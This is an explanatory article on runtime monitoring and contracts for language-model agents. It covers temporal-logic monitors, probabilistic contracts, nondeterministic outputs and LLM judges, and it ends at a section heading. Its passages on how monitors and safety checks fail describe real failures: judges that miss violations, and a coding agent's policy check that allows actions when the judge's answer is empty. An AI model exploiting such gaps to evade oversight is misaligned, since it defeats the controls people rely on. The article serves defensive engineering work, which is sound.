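# Runtime verification of stochastic language models

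## What do runtime verification and design by contract assume about a program?

Runtime verification checks software while it runs. An engineer states a requirement in a precise language, and a tool turns it into a small program, called a monitor, that follows the system step by step and reports whether the requirement holds. Design by contract applies to individual components. Each one carries a written statement of what its callers must provide and what it must deliver in return, and the computer can evaluate those conditions at every call. Both methods were developed for ordinary programs, whose conditions a computer can evaluate exactly. A language model, by contrast, writes text by drawing one word or word fragment after another from a probability distribution, and many of the requirements people want to impose on it concern what the text means.

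Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a refund assistant. The model talks to customers and can call tools, which are programs that look up an order, check a customer's identity, fetch the shop's refund policy or pay money back. The shop sets two rules. Rule 1 is that the customer's identity must be checked before any refund is paid. Rule 2 is that the retrieved policy text must support every statement the assistant makes about refund policy. Classical methods are very good at checking Rule 1 but almost no help in checking Rule 2.

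### Traces and monitors

An event is anything the monitor can observe, such as a customer's message, a tool call, the tool's result or a reply. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run. A monitor can check the trace as it grows or read it from a log afterwards. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* describes a requirement as a set of permitted traces, and the monitor's task as checking whether the observed trace belongs to that set.

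Model checking is harder than runtime verification because it must determine whether every trace the system could produce belongs to the set of allowed traces. This requires a complete model of the system, and the number of states in such a model tends to become unmanageably large. Runtime verification needs only visible events, so it also works on a black box. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that this makes language models natural candidates for runtime verification, since they are opaque, random, continually revised and impractical to verify before deployment. However, runtime verification checks only the runs it observes, so a run without violations doesn't prove that the next run will also have none.

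Testing has the same gap, but a tester picks the inputs, whereas a monitor takes whatever the customers type. Some testers attach an "oracle" to the system, a program that checks properties of the outputs, much like a monitor. The main difference is that people usually write oracles by hand, while a tool generates the monitor from the requirement.

### Rules over time and their three verdicts

Many requirements concern order, and the usual language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "a refund goes out now", and adds operators for time. "Always $p$" means that $p$ is true at every step from now on. "Eventually $p$" means that $p$ is true now or at some later step. "$p$ until $q$" means that $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it.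 Rule 1 becomes

$$\neg\,\text{refund}\ \ \text{until}\ \ \text{check},$$

where "check" stands for an identity check that succeeded. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of exactly this shape, in which a program must not start any new thread until it has finished initialising.

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, but a monitor has only the finite beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is *violated* if no possible continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, *satisfied* if every possible continuation would, and *undecided* otherwise. For Rule 1, the monitor is a machine with three states. It starts in "undecided", and a refund moves it to "violated" while a successful check moves it to "satisfied". Both of those states are final, so monitoring can stop once it reaches either one. One check therefore covers all later refunds in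 the conversation, and a shop that wants a fresh check for each refund needs a different formula. Bauer and colleagues' general construction, which they prove correct, produces a monitor that gives each final verdict at the earliest step where the trace determines it.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) note in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that the standard "until" operator is strong, meaning that $q$ must eventually happen. The formula therefore requires the assistant to check identity at some point in every conversation, even with a customer who only wants the opening hours. The shop presumably means something weaker, that either no refund ever goes out or none goes out until a check. The monitor is the same for both versions because they get the same verdict on every unfinished trace. The two versions differ only on an infinite conversation with neither a refund nor a check, which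 violates the strong version and satisfies the weak one. Anyone who reads "undecided" in the log has to know which version the shop meant.

Some reasonable requirements never get a final verdict. Amjad and colleagues give a two-line proof for the requirement "every request is eventually answered". Any finite trace can continue with only unanswered requests, which violates the requirement, or with only answers, which satisfies it. Every finite trace is therefore undecided, and a monitor for this requirement is useless. Such requirements are not rare. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulae from a survey of real software specifications, and 43 of those monitors had only one state, "undecided".

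Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast the open-ended rule with one that requires an answer within five time units. With this deadline, the monitor can report a violation once a request has gone unanswered for too long, because no later event can undo it. The monitor still can't report that the rule is satisfied, since the next request may go unanswered. That's fine in practice because the shop wants to hear about violations.

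Researchers disagree about what "monitorable" should mean. The loosest definition that Amjad and colleagues compare requires only that some finite trace gets a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues require that a final verdict stay possible whatever has happened so far. The strictest definition requires that every infinite trace eventually get a final verdict. Rule 1 meets Bauer and colleagues' definition but not the strictest one, because a conversation with no refund and no check stays undecided for as long as it lasts. The open-ended request rule does not meet any of these definitions.

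All this applies to traces that may still grow. Once the shop closes a conversation, its trace is complete, and older variants of LTL can be used to evaluate "eventually answered" as true or false. That result comes too late to help the customer.

### Contracts and blame

A temporal rule covers a whole run, while a contract applies at a single boundary between two components. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's duty benefits the other, since the client gets a delivery and the courier need not handle a parcel that is too heavy or unpaid for.

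In software, the client's duty becomes a precondition, which must be true when the call begins, and the supplier's duty becomes a postcondition, which must be true when the call returns. Meyer adds the invariant, a condition that must be true of an object after its creation and after every outside call on it, though it may be false during an operation. He builds on work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra on proving programs correct, and takes the invariant directly from Hoare. For the shop's payment tool, the precondition might be that the trace contains a successful identity check, and the postcondition that the ledger shows the payment. The invariant might be that the refunds on an order never total more than its price.

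This scheme is attractive because a broken condition shows where the bug is. If the precondition is false, the bug is in the caller; if the postcondition is false, it is in the component. *Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002) blames the developer who wrote the faulty call or procedure, and a footnote explains that programmers should answer for shoddy work. The practical aim is to find the faulty part quickly and fix or replace it.

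The scheme carries over well to the refund assistant. If the assistant calls the payment tool without an identity check, it has broken the tool's precondition, and the assistant is at fault, not the tool. Rule 2 serves as a postcondition on the assistant's replies. If the retrieval tool fetches last year's policy and the assistant repeats it faithfully, the customer gets false information, but the assistant has followed Rule 2 and the retrieval tool is at fault.

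Meyer also worked out when one component can replace another. The replacement may require less of its callers or guarantee them more, but not the reverse. A shop that moves its assistant to a newer model relies on this rule, even if nobody has checked that the new model follows it.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

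$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the formula with a toy example of a customer-support agent much like the shop's. The agent can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0), and each move is treated as a single token. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the agent usually looks up the order but escalates the same case one time in five. At temperature 0.5 the probability of a lookup rises to 87%. The software then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole calculation, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the conversation.

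A model's outputs can differ even at temperature zero, though many engineers expect them to be identical. At that setting the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a large open model answered one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

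The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch determines the order of the sums. The scores for one user's message therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are writing at that moment, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (about 0.2%), always where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. Because an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, even this low rate can affect many answers. In their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

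The effect doesn't grow steadily with load, either. One test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a fixed prompt in batches of different sizes. With a batch of 8, the output differed from that of the prompt run alone starting at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 reproduced it exactly. The variation can also affect accuracy. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across hardware and batch settings, but barely varied with more precise arithmetic.

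This kind of rounding is deterministic, so the same batch on the same machine gives the same result. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of that fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. But a shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't control the batch, so the variation is effectively random to the shop.

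### Four assumptions that fail

Classical monitoring needs predicates, conditions that are true or false of an output or event, and an exact way to evaluate them. Bauer and colleagues start with properties that are true or false in each state. Meyer's conditions are expressions that a program can compute, and they can be elaborate; one of his examples tests whether a graph contains a loop. Ordinary code can check Rule 1, because a tool call leaves a record that the code can read. Rule 2 depends on whether the policy supports what the assistant says, which is sometimes unclear. Suppose the policy reads "unopened items may be returned within 30 days". If the assistant tells a customer that opened items can be returned too, the text plainly doesn't support it, but if the assistant says "you have a month", it's hard to tell whether the text does. No known program computes "supports" the way a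 program finds a loop in a graph, so the shop has to rely on a person or a fallible model, often another language model acting as a judge.

Design by contract also assumes that every violation proves a defect. Meyer writes that a runtime violation is "always the manifestation of a software bug". An assistant that follows Rule 2 in 99 replies out of 100 can still be called defective, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. A better prompt or more training changes the probability of a violation, so a contract for such a component has to specify how often it may fail. If the checker is fallible, a reported violation may also be a false alarm.

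Debugging normally relies on reproducing a failure by running the program again on the same input. Concurrent programs made this difficult long before language models did. Bauer and colleagues give the example of C++ programs that initialise their parts in an unpredictable order. Replaying an agent's run requires fixing more than the random seed. Hydari and Iqbal also list the model version and batching, the retrieved documents and memory, the timing of retries, and every answer from a live database. Even if nobody can make the assistant repeat a conversation, ordinary code can recheck the stored trace against Rule 1 and reach the same verdict. If a language model checks Rule 2, its verdict on the same trace may change when it checks again.

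Finally, both methods assume that the checker is more reliable than whatever it checks. Meyer insists that any function in a contract be "of unimpeachable quality", and Findler requires that evaluating a condition change nothing in the program. Bauer's monitors come with a correctness proof. A language model that checks Rule 2 has no such proof and can misread a policy just as the assistant can, so the shop has to measure how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

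A "positive" here is an output that the checker flags as a violation. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of compliant outputs that the checker flags. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of real violations that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are violations, and it describes the assistant rather than the checker.

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies and breaks Rule 2 in 200 of them, a base rate of 2%. A checker with a false negative rate of 10% catches 180 of those and misses 20. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 replies that followed the rule.

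To measure either error rate, the shop needs a trusted label, called ground truth, for each reply in a sample. The log provides these labels for Rule 1, but for Rule 2 a person has to compare the reply with the policy text and decide, and two careful people may well disagree about "a month".

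## What can a contract promise when the output is random?

In Meyer's scheme, a postcondition is true whenever the call returns. A shop can't write that about an assistant that draws its words at random, so it has to promise something weaker. For Rule 2, which says that the policy text must support what the assistant says, it could make three different claims:

1. The per-output claim: this particular reply meets Rule 2.
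2. The per-call claim: a call produces a reply that meets Rule 2 with probability at least $p$, provided that customers' questions come from a stated distribution.
3. The per-session claim: with probability at least $p$, every reply in a whole conversation meets Rule 2.

One trace can settle only the per-output claim, because the other two also cover conversations that haven't happened yet.

The per-call probability $p$ depends on the stated distribution of questions. Suppose 1% of questions concern opened items, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Then $p$ is 99%, but every customer who asks about an opened item gets a false answer. If the share of such questions rises to 5% after Christmas, $p$ falls to 95% although the assistant hasn't changed.

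Going from calls to sessions is harder. Take a conversation of 50 calls, each of which meets the rule with probability 0.99. If failures are independent, the whole conversation meets it with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. But the per-call claim doesn't include independence. Without it, the shop can only use the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

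$$\Pr(\text{no failure in 50 calls}) \ge 1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$$

In the worst case, no two failures share a conversation, so half of all conversations contain exactly one failure. If all the failures instead fall in the same 1% of conversations, the other 99% are clean. With a per-call success rate of 0.99, the share of conversations without a failure can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the failures cluster.

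Independence matters much less if the shop wants to promise that 99% of these conversations are clean. The assistant can then fail at most once in about 4,975 calls if failures are independent, and once in 5,000 under the union bound. Either way, it has to fail about 50 times less often than it does at 0.99.

The shop can still make Meyer's unconditional promise when ordinary code can determine whether an output meets the condition. It can check every output and release only those that pass, so every released output meets the condition, however random the model is. The randomness then affects whether the customer gets an answer. This works for Rule 1, because the payment tool can block any refund that lacks an identity check. It doesn't work for Rule 2 as long as the checker makes mistakes.

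### Blame after a single violation

Suppose a checker flags one reply under Rule 2. The assistant may have produced an unlikely reply while still meeting its promised 99%. Somebody may have edited the prompt and made such replies more common. The retrieval tool may have returned the wrong policy, which violates the assistant's precondition. Or the reply may be fine and the checker wrong.

If an assistant's true failure rate is 1% and failures are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 calls, so one violation is hardly evidence against it. The chance of five or more is only about 0.3%. But a checker with a 5% false positive rate raises about five flags on 100 perfect replies, so the shop has to know the checker's error rates before it blames the assistant for five flags.

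A broken precondition is easier to establish, provided that the trace records what each lookup returned. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes labelling each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty (the lookup worked and found nothing), failed or out of date. If any required evidence is unresolved, the agent must either decline to conclude or pass the case to a person, and it must name what is missing. For example, if the shop's policy lookup times out, an assistant that answers from memory breaks this contract, even if the answer is right. It can keep the contract by telling the customer that it can't reach the policy, in which case the shop should repair the lookup.

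Song also allows the checker to return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules but is left out of the score for quality rules. Before a release, the agent has to pass the same scenario in $k$ trials, because one pass is little evidence that a random system is reliable. Even ten passes in a row are weak evidence, since an agent with a 90% success rate passes all ten about 35% of the time. Song illustrates the method with worked cases but doesn't test it in a controlled experiment.

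### A contract around each model call

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that puts a contract around every call to a language model. The programmer first declares types for the input and output. Each type lists its fields, the kind of value each field holds and a description that also guides the model. The refund assistant's output might have one field for the reply and another for the policy sentences it relies on. The programmer then writes preconditions and postconditions as functions that either return true or raise an error with an explanation.

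In these functions, ordinary code can easily confirm that each quoted sentence appears in the retrieved policy, but checking Rule 2 requires some kind of judge.

At each call, the layer checks the input's type and the preconditions, has the model generate an output, and checks the output's type and the postconditions. When a check fails, the layer can send the error message back to the model and request a correction, up to a set number of attempts. Each request also includes the earlier errors so that the model doesn't repeat them.

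The layer can repair inputs in the same way, which Meyer's scheme doesn't do. This is convenient, but it hides the caller's mistake. If an order number is missing, for example, the model may invent one in the right format.

Finally, the component's original method always runs, whether or not the checks passed. It can return the raw output or a safe default of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei wants a failed contract to degrade the service rather than stop it. As a result, a caller can no longer assume that the postcondition holds just because the call returned. For the shop, a default such as "a colleague will answer this question" is harmless because it contains no claim about policy, but the raw output could be the reply that failed Rule 2.

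The layer's success probability is the share of independent runs in which every condition passes. Leoveanu-Condrei simplifies the reporting by multiplying the success rates of groups of conditions as if the groups were independent. For three groups at 90% each, this gives 73%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The paper's boldest claim is that agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent "with respect to those contracts". Leoveanu-Condrei allows them to differ in success probability, in cost and in how demanding a contract they could satisfy. With those exceptions, the claim is nearly true by definition and gives a shop little reason to treat two agents as interchangeable. An assistant that answers every policy question with "please see our website" never breaks Rule 2, but a shop wouldn't replace a helpful assistant with it. Even agents with equal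 success probabilities can fail on different questions, since one may fail on a random 1% of questions and another on every question about opened items.

Meyer's rule for substitution can still apply in a weaker form, where the new agent must do at least as well over the same distribution of inputs. Checking this requires measuring the new agent's performance. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that when a developer replaces the model, the contract's structure carries over but its probabilities must be estimated from new data.

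### Contracts for whole sessions

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, writes contracts for sessions and separates constraints by how much a lapse matters. Hard constraints must hold at every step, for example "never reveal personal data". Soft constraints, such as a professional tone, may fail for a while if the agent recovers. Let $S_t$ be the share of soft constraints that hold at step $t$. An agent $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfies a contract over a session of $T$ steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start,

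$$\Pr(\text{all hard constraints hold at every step}) \ge p$$

and

$$\Pr(\text{whenever } S_t < 1-\delta,\ S_{t'} \ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } \min(t+k,\,T)) \ge p.$$

With ten soft constraints, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two or more at once, it must return to at most one violation within three steps.

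Both conditions are per-session claims, so $p = 0.99$ is a demanding target. With $k = 3$, however, the soft condition allows violations in three turns out of four. An agent can repeatedly break the limit for three turns and comply for one, and it still satisfies the definition as long as the session ends on a compliant turn. That may be tolerable for tone, but Rule 2 shouldn't be a soft constraint if the customer reads the reply before the agent recovers.

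Bhardwaj adds a drift score $D$ between 0 and 1. It combines the weighted share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix. The theory treats drift as a random process with a steady upward push $\alpha$, a correction proportional to the current drift with strength $\gamma$, and random noise of size $\sigma$:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

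Suppose the push is $\alpha = 0.02$ per turn and the correction removes drift at a rate of $\gamma = 0.2$ per turn. The two balance where $0.2 \times D = 0.02$, which gives $D^* = \alpha/\gamma = 0.1$. An agent that starts with no drift reaches about 0.07 on average after 6 turns and 0.09 after 12.

Bhardwaj calls $D^*$ a drift bound, but it is a long-run average, and drift in the model exceeds it half the time. The theorem also gives a real upper bound, which depends on the noise. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the long-run probability that drift exceeds 0.2 is below 1%. The abstract emphasises the condition $\gamma > \alpha$, but this ensures only that average drift stays below 1, which is true of any score that can't exceed 1.

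The mathematics is standard for this type of process, but it is doubtful whether agents behave like one. The theorem assumes that the push, the correction and the noise stay constant through the session. Its simplest bounds also assume that drift has already settled, which Bhardwaj concedes may not be true of six-turn sessions.

It also assumes that the constraints are evaluated correctly. Bhardwaj's software reads fields such as a tone score, which another program has to supply. In the experiments, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all 12 constraints at every turn. A violation that the judge misses lowers the measured drift, so any bound applies to the judge's verdicts and not directly to the agent's behaviour. Bhardwaj announces figures for the agreement between the judge and a human expert but doesn't report them.

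### What the 1,980 sessions found

The experiments cover 1,980 sessions, with 420 spread across seven models and the other 1,560 across only four of them. All the experiments use the same ten tasks and a contract for a financial adviser. In the main comparison, contracted agents had the rules in their prompt, a monitor and one attempt to correct each turn with a soft violation. Uncontracted agents had none of these.

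Contracted agents committed an average of 6.15 soft violations per session, and uncontracted agents 0.10. According to the abstract, contracted agents detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that "uncontracted baselines miss entirely". The uncontracted agents had no detector while they ran, but they also had almost no violations to detect. Bhardwaj ran the same evaluator over their recorded conversations afterwards and found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session.

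Bhardwaj interprets this as a "transparency effect" and compares the contract to a test suite, which reveals bugs without causing them. The comparison fails because a test suite run on both versions of a program also finds the old version's bugs. Either the contract made the agents break more soft rules, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently. The contracted agents averaged about one soft violation per turn, which would fit a single constraint that failed nearly every time, perhaps because of the set-up.

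The gains for hard constraints are much smaller and more believable. Average compliance was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it, and the difference was statistically significant for only two models. The gains probably come from putting the rules in the prompt, since the monitor recorded hard violations without correcting them.

The experiment provides little support for the drift theorem. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169, and the other three models also drifted more in the second half. A process that settles towards a level should instead rise early and then flatten out. The abstract's figure of $D^* < 0.27$ matches the highest drift at any turn, 0.264, which is not an estimate of $\alpha/\gamma$. Bhardwaj reports no drift figures for agents without contracts, on the grounds that they have nothing to drift from, so the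 experiment can't show that contracts reduce drift.

In another test, Bhardwaj switched off recovery for four models. According to the theory, weaker correction should mean more drift, but drift and soft compliance were the same to three decimal places with and without recovery. This is strange for what Bhardwaj describes as independent sets of 30 random sessions, and it makes the experiment hard to trust as a test of recovery.

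### Probabilities that pass from one component to the next

Probabilistic contracts are older than language model agents. In 2010 and 2011, Benoît Delahaye, Benoît Caillaud and Axel Legay published a method for designing random systems from components that have such contracts. In Bensalem and colleagues' account, each contract pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability if the assumption is true. In a chain, one component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption.

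Suppose the shop's retrieval tool fetches the current policy with probability 0.98, and the assistant, given the current policy, follows it with probability 0.99. Both happen with probability $0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.970$. This calculation does not assume the two events are independent, because the 0.99 is conditional on successful retrieval. Reliability falls quickly in longer chains. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, five agents each meet their contract 95% of the time and four handovers each work 98% of the time, so the whole chain works about 71% of the time.

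Any breach of the assumption voids the guarantee completely. If the retrieval tool fetches last year's policy, the assistant's 0.99 guarantee no longer applies, even if the two versions differ by one comma. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually as the assumption fails. They acknowledge that this requires a way to measure how far apart the texts that language models handle are in meaning, which nobody yet has.

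They mainly argue that a safe agent needs three separate layers of checks. For example, if a robot brings water to residents of a care home, the first layer checks the plan against the carer's instructions and the home's rules, the second checks whether current conditions in the building allow it, and the third controls the robot's speed and force as it moves. Each later layer needs information that doesn't exist when the previous one runs, so one early check can't replace all three.

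The point about timing is sound, but the choice of three layers is specific to the robot. A refund assistant has no moving parts for the third layer to control, though its conditions also become checkable at different times. The shop can check a customer's identity before it pays a refund, but it can't check a reply against the policy until both texts exist.

Bensalem and colleagues also warn that ordinary statistics don't apply directly to an agent's steps, because each step depends on earlier ones. This is less of a problem for whole conversations, which can be close to independent if the model and the mix of customers stay fixed. The shop can then estimate its per-session figure from a sample of conversations.

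### Contracts in real code

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. It sorts the constraints at each site by how strongly the program enforces them.

The shop's rule that a refund must not exceed the order's price illustrates the three levels. The rule is prompt-only if the shop only tells the assistant to follow it. It is code-checked if the payment tool compares the amount with the price and rejects anything larger. It is capability-bound if the assistant's only refund tool takes an order number and no amount, so the assistant cannot request more. A prompt-only constraint supports at best a per-call claim, with a $p$ that depends on the model. The two stronger levels can support a promise about every refund if the code is correct.

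Of the 5,017 constraints the researchers found in the code, 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% were capability-bound and about 22% were prompt-only. The prompt-only constraints included 268 rules about the output's form, such as a maximum list length, that code could have checked.

To find out what was missing, the researchers needed a standard that didn't come from the code. One AI agent described what each call was for, and another, which never saw the code, derived the constraints that purpose required. A third agent extracted the constraints the code actually implemented, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the work, some in full and some by sampling, and made 17,428 judgements in total.

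The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. Comparing those two percentages is a little unfair, because a call site needs only one check on each side to count in the 82% but must meet every constraint to count in the 5.3%. Each task at a call site had a median of four expected constraints, and a program that independently met each with probability 37% would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The 63% is more informative, though it counts many partial successes as failures. The program covered some cases but not others for 39% of the expected constraints, and had nothing at all for 15%. Other analysts might also have drawn up different expected contracts.

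The typical failure was to check the reply's form when the program needed to check its content. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is acceptable. It rejects the topic only if the answer starts with "No", so "no" in lower case counts as approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model decides whether an action complies with a policy. If the model's answer is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action.

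The researchers found no security consequences for most gaps. Of 1,697 gaps, they judged 290 technically exploitable, and for 114 of those, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack. These 114 gaps represented 60 distinct faults, of which the researchers could trigger 38. Patches that enforced the missing constraint in code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and stopped every variant in 23 of them.

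The faults that didn't trigger are further evidence against treating models as interchangeable. In 15 of those 22 cases, harm was avoided only because the model, or a safety filter in the service running it, declined to produce the dangerous output. Weng and colleagues warn that a different model in the same program might not decline. A check in code would still work after a change of model, but code can't express every constraint. Some of the 15 incomplete patches stayed incomplete because the missing check required a judgement about meaning, as Rule 2 does.

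## How can a checker decide whether a text meets a requirement about its meaning?

The shop can't write Rule 2 as code, so it needs a checker that can assess a text's meaning. Of the several kinds available, those that can handle more questions tend to be less exact.

### From code to people

Ordinary code is exact, but it can only check form and records, and it rejects good answers written in a way its author didn't expect. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a grading program that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…".

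A small classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to answer one fixed question, such as whether a message is abusive. It is fast and takes little compute, but each new question requires new training. A classifier that reads only the reply can't check Rule 2, because the answer also depends on the policy.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. That is almost exactly the question in Rule 2. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) discusses SummaC, a 2022 checker for summaries that compares the source and the summary sentence by sentence. This can fail when the policy spreads a rule over two sentences. If one sentence allows returns within 30 days and another excludes headphones, the model may find support for returning headphones in the first and miss the exception.

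An LLM judge is a language model instructed to act as a checker. It can attempt any question that can be put into words. A person can do the same and may also notice when a question makes no sense, but people are slow. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes per example to settle contested cases of whether a document supports a statement. At that pace, checking 10,000 replies would take about 670 hours.

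Anthropic's guide includes an example of a refund agent much like the shop's. Code confirms that the agent called the identity and refund tools, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply is based on the retrieved policy. The guide advises against testing for a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents often find other valid sequences. Rule 1 is an exception because all it requires is a particular order. The shop should check this rule with code, especially since LLM judges are weak on rules about order.

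### How an LLM judge works

The shop first writes a rubric that defines what the judge has to decide and what each verdict means. It then gives the judge everything the verdict depends on. For Rule 2, this includes the retrieved policy, the reply and usually the customer's question, because a reply like "yes, you can" can't be understood without the question.

The rubric also sets the form of the answer, such as yes/no or a score from 1 to 5. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked models whether a news summary contained anything its article didn't support. The model had to write a reason, followed by the exact unsupported words or "none", and code turned that into a yes or no. The reason comes first because a model writes one token at a time, so a verdict can't draw on reasoning written after it.

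If the judge answers immediately, software can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as well as the printed word. The judge prints "yes" whether that token's probability is 55% or 99%, but the shop may want a person to review the 55% case. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of using these probabilities.

These probabilities can mislead. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) compares the scores of two verdict tokens at the first position with the verdict that the judge writes when it can continue. The scores and the written verdict diverge when the judge would have started with some other word, because the software is then comparing two tokens that the judge wasn't about to write. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), when a judge reasons first, its verdict token only copies a decision already in the reasoning, so a probability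 near 100% doesn't show that the decision was easy.

The wording of the rubric also affects a judge's verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts made them less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points. Because a judge can raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, or the reverse, while its accuracy stays the same, any change to the prompt or model requires measuring both error rates again.

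Finally, the judge's output is random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict, and setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency without removing it. The test was hard because the answers were close in quality and their order varied between runs. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability.

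Voting removes only random error. If a judge wrongly passes a particular claim 70% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs passes it 92% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports this kind of problem in essay marking, where each judge scored consistently but erred in its own direction.

### Rule 2, claim by claim

Suppose the policy reads: "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days. Refunds go to the original payment method." The assistant writes: "You have a month to return the headphones, even if you've opened them, and we'll refund your card." A model first splits this reply into claims:

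- The customer has a month to return the headphones.
- The customer can return them after opening them.
- The refund will go to the customer's card.

The judge then compares each claim with the policy. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) includes a prompt for doing both steps in one call. The model must label each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and give short quotes as evidence. The claim about opened headphones fails because the policy allows returns only of unopened items. The claim about the card depends on how the customer paid, so the judge needs the order record as well as the policy.

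Careful readers can disagree about whether "a month" meets Rule 2. One may accept it because people commonly use the phrase to mean 30 days. Another may object that a customer who receives the headphones on 1 July and returns them on 1 August is within a month but one day past the policy's deadline. Both readers understand the texts, but they disagree about how precise the rule requires the assistant to be.

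Labeling a claim "ambiguous" records this disagreement, but the shop still has to decide how to count the claim. The faithfulness score in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* counts ambiguous claims together with supported ones, so a reply with only ambiguous claims would score 100%.

Models are good at splitting a text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated its response, and 13 others could not be understood without the surrounding text.

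It is less clear whether splitting a text into claims improves verdicts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested checkers on four collections of summaries with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a checker catches and the share of good ones it passes. One small trained checker scored 68.8% when it read claim by claim and 62.5% when it read whole summaries. GPT-4o scored lower on claims (73.0%) than on whole summaries (up to 77.4%), though the prompts also differed. It may have done worse on claims because a false alarm on any one of them fails the whole summary. Splitting still shows the shop which claim to correct.

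### What counts as the right answer

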